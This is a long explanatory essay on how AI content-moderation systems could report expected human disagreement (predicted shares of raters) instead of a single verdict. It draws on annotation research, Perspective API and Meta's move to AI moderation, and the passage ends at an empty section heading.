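# Reporting expected human disagreement in AI content judgments

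## What a single verdict leaves out

Social media companies, news sites and AI developers sort large amounts of text and imagery under labels such as "toxic", "hateful" or "severe". Each label they assign is a content judgment. Human reviewers used to make most of the difficult judgments, but that changed quickly after 2020, when the pandemic cut the moderation workforce and platforms turned to software to make up for the loss. By 2026, according to the digital-rights group EFF, automated moderation had become the norm.

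A model that makes a content judgment usually returns one verdict ("hateful") or one confidence number ("hateful, 0.6"). People who read the same post often disagree about it, and a verdict doesn't show that disagreement. The alternative is a reported split, in which the model predicts what share of a stated group of people, the rater population, would give each label. For example, it might predict that 60% of a country's adult users would call a comment moderate and 40% would call it severe.

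### From written policy to action

The process starts with a written policy. Facebook's definition of hate speech, for instance, began with "a direct attack on people based on what we call protected characteristics", such as race, religion or disability. A company or research team then pays or asks people, called annotators, to label a sample of posts according to the policy. Usually only a handful of annotators read each post, and they often disagree. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes the common practice of keeping the label that most of them chose, called the majority label, and discarding the other votes.

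Developers train a classifier to reproduce those labels on posts that no annotator has seen. It gives each post a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which has no effect until someone sets a threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human review team. The reviewers' decisions are then used to train the model.

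Large language models shorten this process, because an engineer can paste the policy into the prompt and ask for a verdict without first training a classifier. The engineer still needs annotators' labels to test the verdicts, and often for training too. Meta's newer moderation models, for example, learn from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

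Suppose five annotators rate how severe the harassment is in each of two comments.

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3 moderate, 2 severe | 5 moderate |
| Majority label | moderate | moderate |
| Soft label | 60% moderate, 40% severe | 100% moderate |

The soft label is the split among the few people who voted, and it estimates the split in the whole rater population. With five votes, the estimate is rough. If the population divides 60 to 40 against calling comment A "severe", a new panel of five would still return a "severe" majority about 32% of the time, so the majority label depends a good deal on which raters are on the panel.

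Everyone who later uses the label loses the information that readers disagreed about A. The developer trains the classifier to be as sure about A as about B, because both comments have the same label. An evaluator who tests a model against the labels marks "severe" as an error on either comment, although two of five readers gave that answer for A. A team lead with time to re-check a tenth of the queue cannot pick out A as disputed. Policy maintainers miss a case that their wording did not settle. If the target of comment A appeals, she learns that the company rated it moderate, but not that two of the five readers rated it severe.

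The label also leaves out who the two dissenters were. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They found that young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had personally experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. If both "severe" votes on comment A came from annotators who had experienced harassment, the majority label hides a pattern that a policy team would want to know about.

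### Three readings of 0.6

If a model returns "harassment, 0.6" for a message, the confidence number makes the verdict less emphatic than "yes", but it can have several meanings.

A harassment score of 0.6 could be a prediction that 60% of the rater population would call the message harassment and 40% would not. It could also be a probability about a fact that the model lacks. For example, the message might clearly be banter if the two users are friends and harassment if they are strangers, and the model might estimate a 60% chance that they are strangers. Hardly anyone would disagree about the message once they knew the relationship. Or the score could measure the degree of harassment, with a mild insult near 0.2, a death threat near 1, and this message somewhat past the middle.

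These readings call for different responses, but a threshold at 0.5 treats them all alike. If people would disagree, someone with authority has to decide how much weight to give the 40%. If a fact is missing, a reviewer can check the thread for it. If the harm is moderate, a moderate sanction may fit.

The confusion is easy to find in practice. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google that many publishers have used, rates comments for toxicity, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* ties that term to rudeness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A developer on GitHub, unsure how to read the scores of a different company's models, quoted Perspective's documentation, in which a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. That is the first reading. A tutorial on CSS-Tricks describes a score of 0.5 from the same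 service as "50% toxicity", which sounds like a degree, even though the service's own output marks the value as a probability. Guidance on the site Modsys manages two readings in one passage. It takes 0.9 to mean that 9 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic, and then describes comments scored between 0.3 and 0.7 as ones about which the model is uncertain. But if the score is a share of people, then 0.5 may be a very confident prediction that they would divide evenly. (Whether the predicted shares match the real ones is a question of calibration, and only actual votes can answer it.)

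### Why a number lands in the middle

Even someone who knows which reading the developers intended may not know why a particular score was 0.6. There are three main causes.

Value disagreement is disagreement that remains when people share the same facts, context and reading of the text, so more information would not resolve it. For example, a resident writes under a councillor's post, "You voted to close the shelter. I hope you never sleep well again." Everyone knows who wrote it, to whom, and what it means, but some readers think an elected official has to put up with this, and others call it harassment.

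Disagreement caused by missing information is different, because a fact that nobody in the process has could settle it. "I know where you live" may come from a friend on the way to visit, or from a former partner under a restraining order. Annotators who see only the sentence will guess differently, and the resulting 3–2 vote looks exactly like the vote on the councillor.

Model error occurs when a model fails on a case that informed people would find easy. EFF cites documents leaked from Meta by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which say that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. One competent Arabic reader could recognise most such posts as harmless. But a model with the same weakness might give one of them an uncertain score, such as 0.6, and a moderator would then see the same score as when people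 really disagree.

Telling these causes apart takes evidence from outside the score, such as whether the votes change once annotators see the missing context.

### Where the idea came from

For a long time, researchers attributed nearly all disagreement to annotator error. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979, which many later systems built on, that uses several people's labels to estimate one true label for each item and an error rate for each annotator. The method assigns a high error rate to anyone who often departs from the consensus.

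In a 2015 essay summing up their work on crowdsourcing, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty disputed the assumptions that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found disagreements that persisted when they collected more ratings and varied how much context people saw. Barbara Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation" in 2022 and argued that it affects how researchers should build data, train models and test them.

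A year later, in *Disagreement Matters*, Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023) defined the truth about an item as "the distribution of all labels that a population of annotators could produce", of which a dataset holds only a small sample. A reported split relies on this form of the idea. Weerasooriya and colleagues admit that, taken literally, the definition ignores the near-certainty that some annotators are unreliable. A careless vote counts towards the split as much as a considered one, so annotator quality remains a problem even when the split is the target.

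### Meta's shift to AI moderation

A problem that mostly concerned dataset builders now affects moderation at the scale of Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

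In June the Financial Times reported that AI was already doing about half of the review work. Accounts of that report differ on how much more AI will take over. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives a target of 90% of review tasks by the end of the year, while The Decoder says the share will pass 90% only for some types of content.

Employees told the Guardian that Meta's move to AI moderation was a mess. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), they said that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, and that some of the remaining teams have half the staff they once had. Meta responded in November that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations.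 In the spring, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had urged the company to publish its test results. They wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language.

The employees and Meta could both be right. The employees described their experience but gave no error rates. Meta reported an average without breaking it down by type of content, and an average can improve because decisions about scams get better even as decisions about satire get worse. The early successes Meta listed in March concern phishing, celebrity impersonation, fake shops, hijacked accounts and sexual solicitation. Most of these can be settled by a fact, such as whether a shop is fake. The list has no result for hate speech or bullying, where disagreement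 over values is likely to be most common.

### What counts as a mistake

Someone must decide the right answer for every test item before anyone can say that one system makes 13% fewer mistakes than another. Meta's statement did not explain how its testers did this. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company generally compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the system. Meta also regularly publishes its precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that such figures come from people labeling a sample of posts as "truly violating" or not. Two people may review the same post, and if they disagree,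 a third breaks the tie.

A 2–1 vote therefore counts as the truth in the statistics, just as a 2–0 vote does. This can distort comparisons between models and human reviewers. Suppose reviewers as a population split 60 to 40 on a post, and the majority vote of three reviewers drawn at random sets the right answer. That answer will match the 60% side about 65% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer is then "mistaken" in 35% of such trials, while a single reviewer from the same population, who gives the popular answer only 60% of the time, is "mistaken" in 47%. The model appears to make a quarter fewer mistakes than the human, but only because it answers more consistently. These numbers are invented, and Meta's gain may come largely from real errors that the new systems avoid, but we can't tell from the published average.

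Counting errors makes sense when moderators apply a policy that gives each post one correct answer, even if people disagree about that answer, as they can about a question of law. This is clearly the case for a counterfeit shop, and polling the public about it would be silly. It is less convincing for rules whose key words are "attack" or "harassment". Sang and Stanton cite a study in which two expert moderators labelled the same comments and reached an agreement of only 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In another study they cite, agreement was 0.29 on a similar scale, even though researchers had shown annotators Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct.

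Meta regularly estimates how common violating content is by having people label samples of posts. In late 2025, its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples. One quarter earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave largely the same explanation for a rise in the estimate for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Most people would expect nudity and sexual activity to be easier to define than harassment, but the new training and workflows still raised the Instagram estimate by roughly half.

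## Deciding whether a case needs a verdict, a reported split, or both

Meta's nudity estimate could rise even if the reviewers' own opinions about nudity stayed the same, because Meta had not asked for those opinions. A split over "Does this post break our rule?" means something different from a split over "Do you find this post offensive?", so anyone who wants a model to report a split has to decide which question the split is about.

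### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, named the two ways of asking annotators for labels. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, they put their own views aside and apply the one view set out in the guidelines. A researcher who studies how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, and an engineer whose model must apply a company's policy needs prescriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) likewise recommends prescriptive guidelines for datasets meant to support content moderation. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset builders never chose between the two, and ended up with labels that are neither a proper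 survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

One experiment tested how much annotators' instructions matter. Sixty annotators were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group did the same with only a short definition.

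| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If a share *p* of people call a post hateful, two people picked at random agree about it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 74% is therefore what we would see if every post split about 85 to 15. Agreement of 94% corresponds to about 97 to 3. (Real posts vary, of course, with many near-unanimous ones and some close to even.)

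The control group's result is more surprising. Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The control group seems to have read the definition and then used their own judgment anyway. So a developer who collects labels under a one-sentence policy has probably collected opinions, even if the instructions told annotators to apply a rule. The experiment was small and used posts from a single dataset. Agreement under the detailed guidelines shows that people can apply a rule they may not share, but it doesn't show that the guidelines were good.

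Under descriptive labelling, a 60–40 split reflects real differences between people, and training should not remove it. Under prescriptive labelling, the same split is a fault. Röttger and colleagues call such disagreement "a call to action", because either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Until someone fixes the fault, the decision an author receives depends on which reviewer handles the case.

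The two splits can also differ widely for the same post. Nearly everyone might find a joke about a dead celebrity tasteless, while nearly every trained reviewer agrees that no rule forbids it. A reported split therefore has to specify both the question and the rater population, as in "60% of adult users would call this hateful" or "60% of trained reviewers would find that this breaks the hate speech rule".

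Longer guidelines reduce disagreement among reviewers but don't eliminate it. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak that Röttger and colleagues mention, but some posts will always fall outside what the guidelines cover. A rule also doesn't resolve the value disagreement behind it, because its writers chose a side and others can read the rule and object to that choice.

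### What Perspective API's score meant

Google's Perspective API is the best-known deployed system that reports something like a descriptive split. An archived copy of its home page defines the score as the likelihood that "someone will perceive the text as toxic". Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the models, described the first model as scoring text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Under both descriptions, the score reflects how readers perceive a comment rather than how bad it is.

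Perspective API had a separate attribute for severity, "Severe Toxicity", listed alongside insults, threats and profanity. The CSS-Tricks tutorial treated the main toxicity score as a degree and suggested a filter that would show people "less or more toxic comments". Such a filter would rank some mild insults as more toxic than veiled threats. "This article is stupid" should score high because almost everyone would call it rude, although it does little damage. A veiled threat that only half of readers recognise should score near 0.5.

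Software also turned the score into a verdict. The Coral Project, which makes commenting tools for news sites, offered a plugin that rejected any comment scoring above a threshold, by default 0.8. On the definition above, the plugin would reject a comment that 85% of readers find toxic and allow one that 75% find toxic. That threshold may be reasonable, but an editor who never opened the settings had let someone else decide how many readers must find a comment toxic before it is rejected. The definition also didn't specify who the "someone" was, so the editor couldn't tell whether the predicted readers resembled the site's own.

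Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, is closing the service. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it gives December 31, 2026 as the last day, offers no direct help with migration, and cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Many publishers will presumably switch to general language models, and they will have to define the score again, because asking for "a toxicity score from 0 to 1" doesn't specify what the score means.

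### Reasons to report a split

The most obvious reason to report disagreement is honesty. If a model only calls the angry message to the councillor "harassment", it implies that people who disagree are mistaken. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". I think a verdict that names its rule, such as "this breaks rule 4", is still honest, because it leaves open whether the rule is right. But a bare "hateful" or "offensive" claims more than anyone can support when informed readers disagree.

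A split also keeps minority views visible. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 85% of comments drew some disagreement. That figure includes disagreement about whether people would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform, so it overstates how often they disputed the toxicity label. Even when everyone agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. With disagreement this common, a "disputed" flag would apply to most of the queue and help nobody. The minority's size and makeup both matter, as with the two dissenters on comment A.

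Finally, reporting a split separates the prediction from the decision. A classifier that returns only "remove" has a built-in threshold, usually one that an engineer picked. If the model instead returns the share of people expected to object, a policy team can decide that 80% is enough to hide a comment behind a warning and 50% is not, publish that decision and answer for it. Choosing the population and wording the question still involve value choices, but those are easy to write down and challenge. A worse danger is that a company will tell an angry user that "70% of people objected" to avoid taking responsibility for the threshold it chose.

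### Reasons to give a verdict

People who break the same rule should get the same treatment. In a submission to the Oversight Board on moderation by language models, CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, asked for consistent enforcement regardless of an account's follower count (CyberWell, 2026). OpenAI describes two further advantages of published rules for its own models: people who disagree can still coordinate around them, and nobody can change them without saying so. Public opinion has neither advantage. It can shift without any announcement, and an author can't look up in advance what 60% of users will think of a joke.

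Removing every post above a fixed threshold, such as 80%, may still treat people unequally, because the threshold passes on whatever prejudices the raters have. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so a platform that removed posts by popular vote could punish people for their dialect. A classifier trained on majority labels can do the same, so a verdict protects these users only if it follows a written rule. The public's split should therefore not decide a sanction, but it can still be reported beside a verdict under the rule.

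The need to keep or remove a post is a weaker objection to reporting a split, because it only requires someone to make a decision after the prediction. A threshold can turn any predicted split, such as 58 to 42, into that decision, as the Coral Project's plugin did.

Some content is unlawful whatever people think of it. If a court has ordered a platform to remove a post, users' opinions don't change that obligation, and the same is true of sexual images of children. When the law is clear, the case needs only a verdict. Little is lost by leaving out the public's split, because the public would often be close to unanimous anyway. In a study of eight countries that Röttger and colleagues describe, views on sexually explicit language varied strongly, but people everywhere rated support for mass murder as very harmful. The law is not always clear, and Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive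 legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. In unclear cases, it is useful to predict how judges or trained lawyers would divide, but the public's split remains irrelevant.

False balance is harder to deal with. A model that answers "people disagree about this" when 96% of people are on one side has misled the user without stating anything false. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) makes the general point that one can deceive people using only true facts. Giving the shares helps because they show how lopsided opinion is, but it doesn't help when the question has a factual answer. If a post denies that the Holocaust happened, the model should state what happened, because the number of users who share the doubt has no bearing on the history.

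The problem also returns when the model gives one reason for each side, because two sentences of equal length make the sides look equal. A developer could omit the minority's reason when its share falls below a cutoff such as 5%, but that would also omit the reason given by a small community that correctly recognises a slur against itself. I don't see a cutoff that avoids both problems, so this objection still partly holds.

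Organised groups can make a settled matter look contested by flooding a post with reports or a poll with votes. A reported split is well protected against this because it predicts how a sample of a stated population would answer, and volunteers who vote in a poll are not such a sample. The protection fails if a developer trains the model on user reports, or if the model learned its idea of public opinion from web text that the campaign wrote. A campaign may also persuade real people, in which case an accurate split will include the disagreement the campaign created.

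Groups can also hide hostility. CyberWell documents that people use the juice box emoji as a code for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. Most users wouldn't recognise the code in an otherwise bland post, so their split would make the post look harmless. A written rule applied by someone who knows the code works better here than a reported split.

### Four answers about one post

This example reuses the message to the councillor: "You voted to close the shelter. I hope you never sleep well again." We assume the platform's harassment rule forbids wishing death, disease or serious injury on a person. The shares below are invented.

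| Output form | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Not harassment. |
| Share of people | 42% of the country's adult users would call this harassment. |
| Verdict under the policy plus expected split | Allowed, because the post wishes nobody death, disease or serious injury. 8% of trained reviewers would remove it under this rule; 42% of adult users would call it harassment. |
| Split plus the main reason on each side | 42% of adult users would call this harassment, mainly because it wishes suffering on a named person. 58% would not, mainly because politicians should expect anger about their votes. |

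Reporting only the verdict is shortest, but it hides that nearly half the public disagrees. Reporting only that share would lead a careless engineer to think the case is close under this rule, which it isn't. Reporting the verdict with both splits shows that reviewers would apply the rule consistently and that many users would dislike the result. That dislike is a problem for the people who write the rule, and more review of this post would not solve it.

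**Automatic enforcement** needs a verdict under the policy, because software will act on it before anyone reads an explanation. The system should still record the expected split among trained reviewers. If 8% would remove the post, it can safely stay up. If 45% would, two reviewers picked at random would disagree about half the time, so the software shouldn't treat the answer as settled. The public's 42% should go to the policy team and not affect this post.

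A **reviewer's queue** should show both the verdict and the expected split. The reviewer can then see which rule the model applied and whether colleagues would probably disagree about it, which helps in deciding whether to ask for a second opinion. Seeing the split might also sway the reviewer's own vote, and measuring how much would require experiments. Platforms have no agreed practice to follow. In October, the Oversight Board was still asking the public how LLM moderation systems should route content and when they should pass a case to people, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

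Suppose the rule were stricter and the platform removed the message. The **author's notice** should then give the verdict, the rule and the words that broke it, so that she can dispute the decision, for example by arguing that a sleepless night isn't an injury. A percentage would give her nothing specific to dispute, and it would be a poor explanation where the law requires platforms to give reasons. But if trained reviewers often disagree about posts like hers, the platform should tell her in the notice, because that affects whether an appeal is worth her time.

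When a user asks a chatbot "is this offensive?" without naming a rule, the question is descriptive. Someone who pastes in a draft birthday message for a colleague wants to know how people will take it. A reported split with reasons fits best here, such as "Most people would read this as a joke, but perhaps a quarter would hear a dig at her age." That is more useful than yes or no, and it shows the user what to change. If the user asks whether the message breaks the office code of conduct, the chatbot should give a verdict under that code and add that readers might disagree.

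### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The Spec's value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI had explained in March that objectivity is a default that users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction. That explanation predates the revision, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them philosophically and practically similar. He also notes that users can still explicitly override principles at this level.

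OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of objectivity with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. When the models showed bias, they most often expressed personal opinions, covered the sides unevenly or used emotionally charged language. A chatbot that answered "yes, that's offensive" about a contested political slogan, in its own voice and without mentioning the other view, could show the first two kinds of bias.

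The October Model Spec also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. The passage is about one person's wishes, but the same caution applies to a predicted split, since no one in the rater population has actually judged the case.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to show judgment and nuance where there is "moral uncertainty and disagreement". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) cites the same document as the basis for a more specific duty to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigor, and to help people reach their own conclusions. In a description of Claude's intended character, Anthropic favours setting out different perspectives over offering opinions on topics such as abortion and gun control.

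These passages ask for answers that present each side's reasons fairly, but not for the percentage of people on each side. Stray proposes a test for that kind of answer, which he calls "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the same percentage of each side should approve. The test works whether the sides are equal in number or one is twenty times larger, so it is a good check on the reasons but doesn't help prevent false balance.

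Adding the shares would show how many people hold each view, but it would also put some pressure on the user to agree with the majority. Someone who learns that 85% of people find a phrase offensive may join them without weighing the reasons. A chatbot could reduce that pressure by giving the reasons first and the numbers only if the user asks for them.

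## Telling value disagreement from missing context, ambiguity and error

A soft label of 50% for offensiveness can come from annotators who have different values, or from a comment that insults "them" when nobody can tell who "they" are. If a chatbot tells a user that half of readers would find the comment offensive, and gives one reason for each side, the user will probably assume that the two halves have different values. Finding the actual cause requires reading the text more closely and usually asking the annotators more questions.

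### Five causes of a split vote

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, had a linguist read 2,574 tweets about Covid-19, US presidential elections and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five annotators had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and at least one had dissented. The linguist assigned each disagreement a likely cause.

| Cause | Example | Share of tweets |
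|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | "In a singular voice, art across the world", labelled offensive | 0.5% |
| Ambiguous text, such as sarcasm or metaphor | "Trump is a walking petri dish" | 20% |
| Missing context | "Wtaf, a farce in three parts", without the three parts | 14% |
| Differing values and sensitivities | "2nd wave about to be a bitch" | 66% |

An earlier survey that Sandri and colleagues cite adds a fifth cause, unclear guidelines. If a rule forbids "attacks on religion" but doesn't mention mocking a bishop, careful annotators with the same values may apply it differently.

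The 66% figure is less reliable than it looks. The linguist saw the tweets but not the annotators' reasons, and Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias partly from whether the topic was divisive, which was true of all three topics. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists' chance-corrected agreement was 0.59. About 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause, but the table counts only the first cause. Differing values and missing context often appeared together. Carelessness is rare here probably because the dataset's creators screened out poor annotators, so a team that doesn't screen its annotators should expect more of it.

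### Asking the same annotator again

The simplest test is to show annotators the same post again some weeks later. If someone calls it toxic in March and harmless in April, with no new information, at least one of those judgments was not a settled opinion. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks for subjective tasks. Annotators can be expected to disagree with each other on these tasks, but each person should give roughly the same answer twice.

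An annotator who changes their answer when asked again wasn't necessarily careless. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "Oh, that's just perfect", where even an attentive annotator may change their answer because the words don't settle whether the speaker is being sarcastic. A repeated answer can also be mistaken, because someone who finds sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it will make the same mistake each time. Asking again can therefore separate stable answers from unstable ones, but a stable answer may still rest on a misreading or a guess.

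### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, turned repeat labelling into a correction for test data. They wanted each annotator's primary label, the one the person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers. Suppose an annotator departs from it with probability *p*. Two answers to a yes-or-no question then differ whenever exactly one of them departs, so the rate of self-contradiction is

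*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Few annotators label the same comment twice, so Gordon and colleagues pooled comments with similar vote shares. On comments with about six toxic votes to four non-toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so *p*, the chance that a vote departs from the annotator's primary label, is about 0.18. Correcting for departures in both directions puts the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" at (0.60 − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*), or about 65%, slightly higher than the observed 60%.

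They then scored a toxicity classifier against every annotator's primary label instead of the majority label, using ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would have scored only 0.734, so the real one was already close to the best score possible with one answer per comment. On an ordinary image-recognition task, always giving the majority's answer still matched 91% of primary labels.

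Unstable votes explain little of that fall. The imaginary classifier scored 0.697 against the raw votes, and correcting for the estimated instability raised its score by less than 0.04. Most of the disagreement was between people who would have given the same answers again. But the correction was partial. On 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, it closed only 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and the accuracy based on those annotators' most frequent answers.

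These scores are now mostly of historical interest, because the classifier was an LSTM, a type of network older than today's language models, and because a model that reports a split doesn't have to choose one answer for everybody. But the limit on single verdicts came from the annotators, so a stronger model that still gives one verdict would have the same limit.

### Adding the missing context

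A team can test whether annotators disagree because they lack a fact by showing them the thread and checking whether the disagreement disappears. In this invented example, ten people judge each post. Each column shows a new panel's votes, with "harmless" first and "harassment" second.

| Post | Post alone | Post alone, second panel | Post with thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're dead on Saturday" | 5–5 | 6–4 | 9–1 |
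| "Half this town will celebrate the day you die" | 5–5 | 5–5 | 5–5 |

The first thread shows two friends joking before a football match. Once annotators know that, nearly all of them call the post harmless, so the original split came mostly from guessing. In the second thread, a laid-off miner is writing to the owner who closed the mine. The new panel understands this and still divides evenly.

That makes value disagreement more likely for the second post but doesn't establish it. The thread may leave out an important fact, such as that the owner has been receiving death threats by mail. The total can also hide changes in individual votes, because context may make some readers more lenient and others stricter. Chance also affects a panel of ten. If 70% of a population would call a post harmless, such a panel will still split 5–5 about 10% of the time, and return 9–1 or 10–0 for "harmless"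 about 15% of the time. A team that wants to classify individual posts this way needs larger panels.

The second panel without context is needed because some votes change even when no context is added. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that adding context changed the majority label on 12% of tweets, usually from toxic to non-toxic. The researchers found that context had no particular importance in 31% of these changes. Some of those came from annotators' mistakes, and others from arbitrary choices about tweets that were unclear with or without the thread. A team that skips the second panel would attribute every change to context.

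On average, showing annotators the context does little to increase their agreement. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), agreement was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared 10,000 posts with and without context and found that most toxicity scores did not change. But pairs of annotators in that study already agreed 92% of the time, so most posts had little disagreement that context could remove. The averages are weak evidence about posts on which annotators are evenly split, which are the ones a team would test.

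Context can make annotators judge a post as more or less toxic. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) reviews one study in which the share of tweets labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when annotators saw the thread, and another in which most changed labels went from non-toxic to toxic. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), added context revealed toxicity in some posts about Muslims, women and Black people that annotators had first considered benign. For some target groups, it also increased agreement between annotators inside and outside the group.

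Sometimes the thread doesn't give annotators enough context to judge a comment. Annotators in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) could not tell whether one insult was a joke, or whom a Spanish speaker meant by "monstruo" (monster). They were also told not to guess the speaker's identity, so they could not decide whether one speaker was using a slur or reclaiming it. Disagreement on that example comes partly from the instructions, and a platform that knows more about the speaker might resolve it.

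### Collecting reasons

Annotators can also explain their votes and then check the explanations. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in two rounds. Four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without names, and marked whether each made sense for its label.

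The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it later rejected their own reason. For example, one text said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the sentence paired with it said inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. In the second round, that annotator rejected the reason, presumably because the text gives only the lowest price. Two other annotators accepted the reason.

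Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons, yet 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that turned out to be an error. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed reasons that their own writers had rejected. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only reasons that most of the other annotators accepted. That larger rise is partly automatic, because deleting unpopular labels makes the rest look more uniform. Filtering by majority could also do harm in moderation, where three annotators who don't recognise a coded slur may reject a fourth's correct explanation. It is safer to let only the writer withdraw a vote, and to ask the others whether they understand the reason, not whether they agree with it.

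The error rate doesn't transfer to moderation, because the task was logical inference and the researchers used only sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on. The method is also expensive, since each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, which comes to roughly 20 minutes of paid work per item. A moderation team could afford it for a sample of disputed posts but not for a whole queue.

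Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data with two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When it meant rejecting one's own earlier reason, error rates hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied widely between annotators (1.19). Some items therefore led annotators to disagree with each other without leading them to reject their own earlier reasons. There were only four annotators, so the 1.19 figure mainly describes those four people.

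Annotators' reasons can also help show why they disagree about the miner's post. Five annotators might write that nobody should have to read such a thing, and the other five that a man who ruined a town should expect anger. If all ten understand both reasons and keep their votes, they almost certainly disagree about values. If half read the message as a threat and half as a prediction, the text is ambiguous. If they cite different clauses of the policy, the guidelines need revising.

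### Checking whether votes follow beliefs or identity

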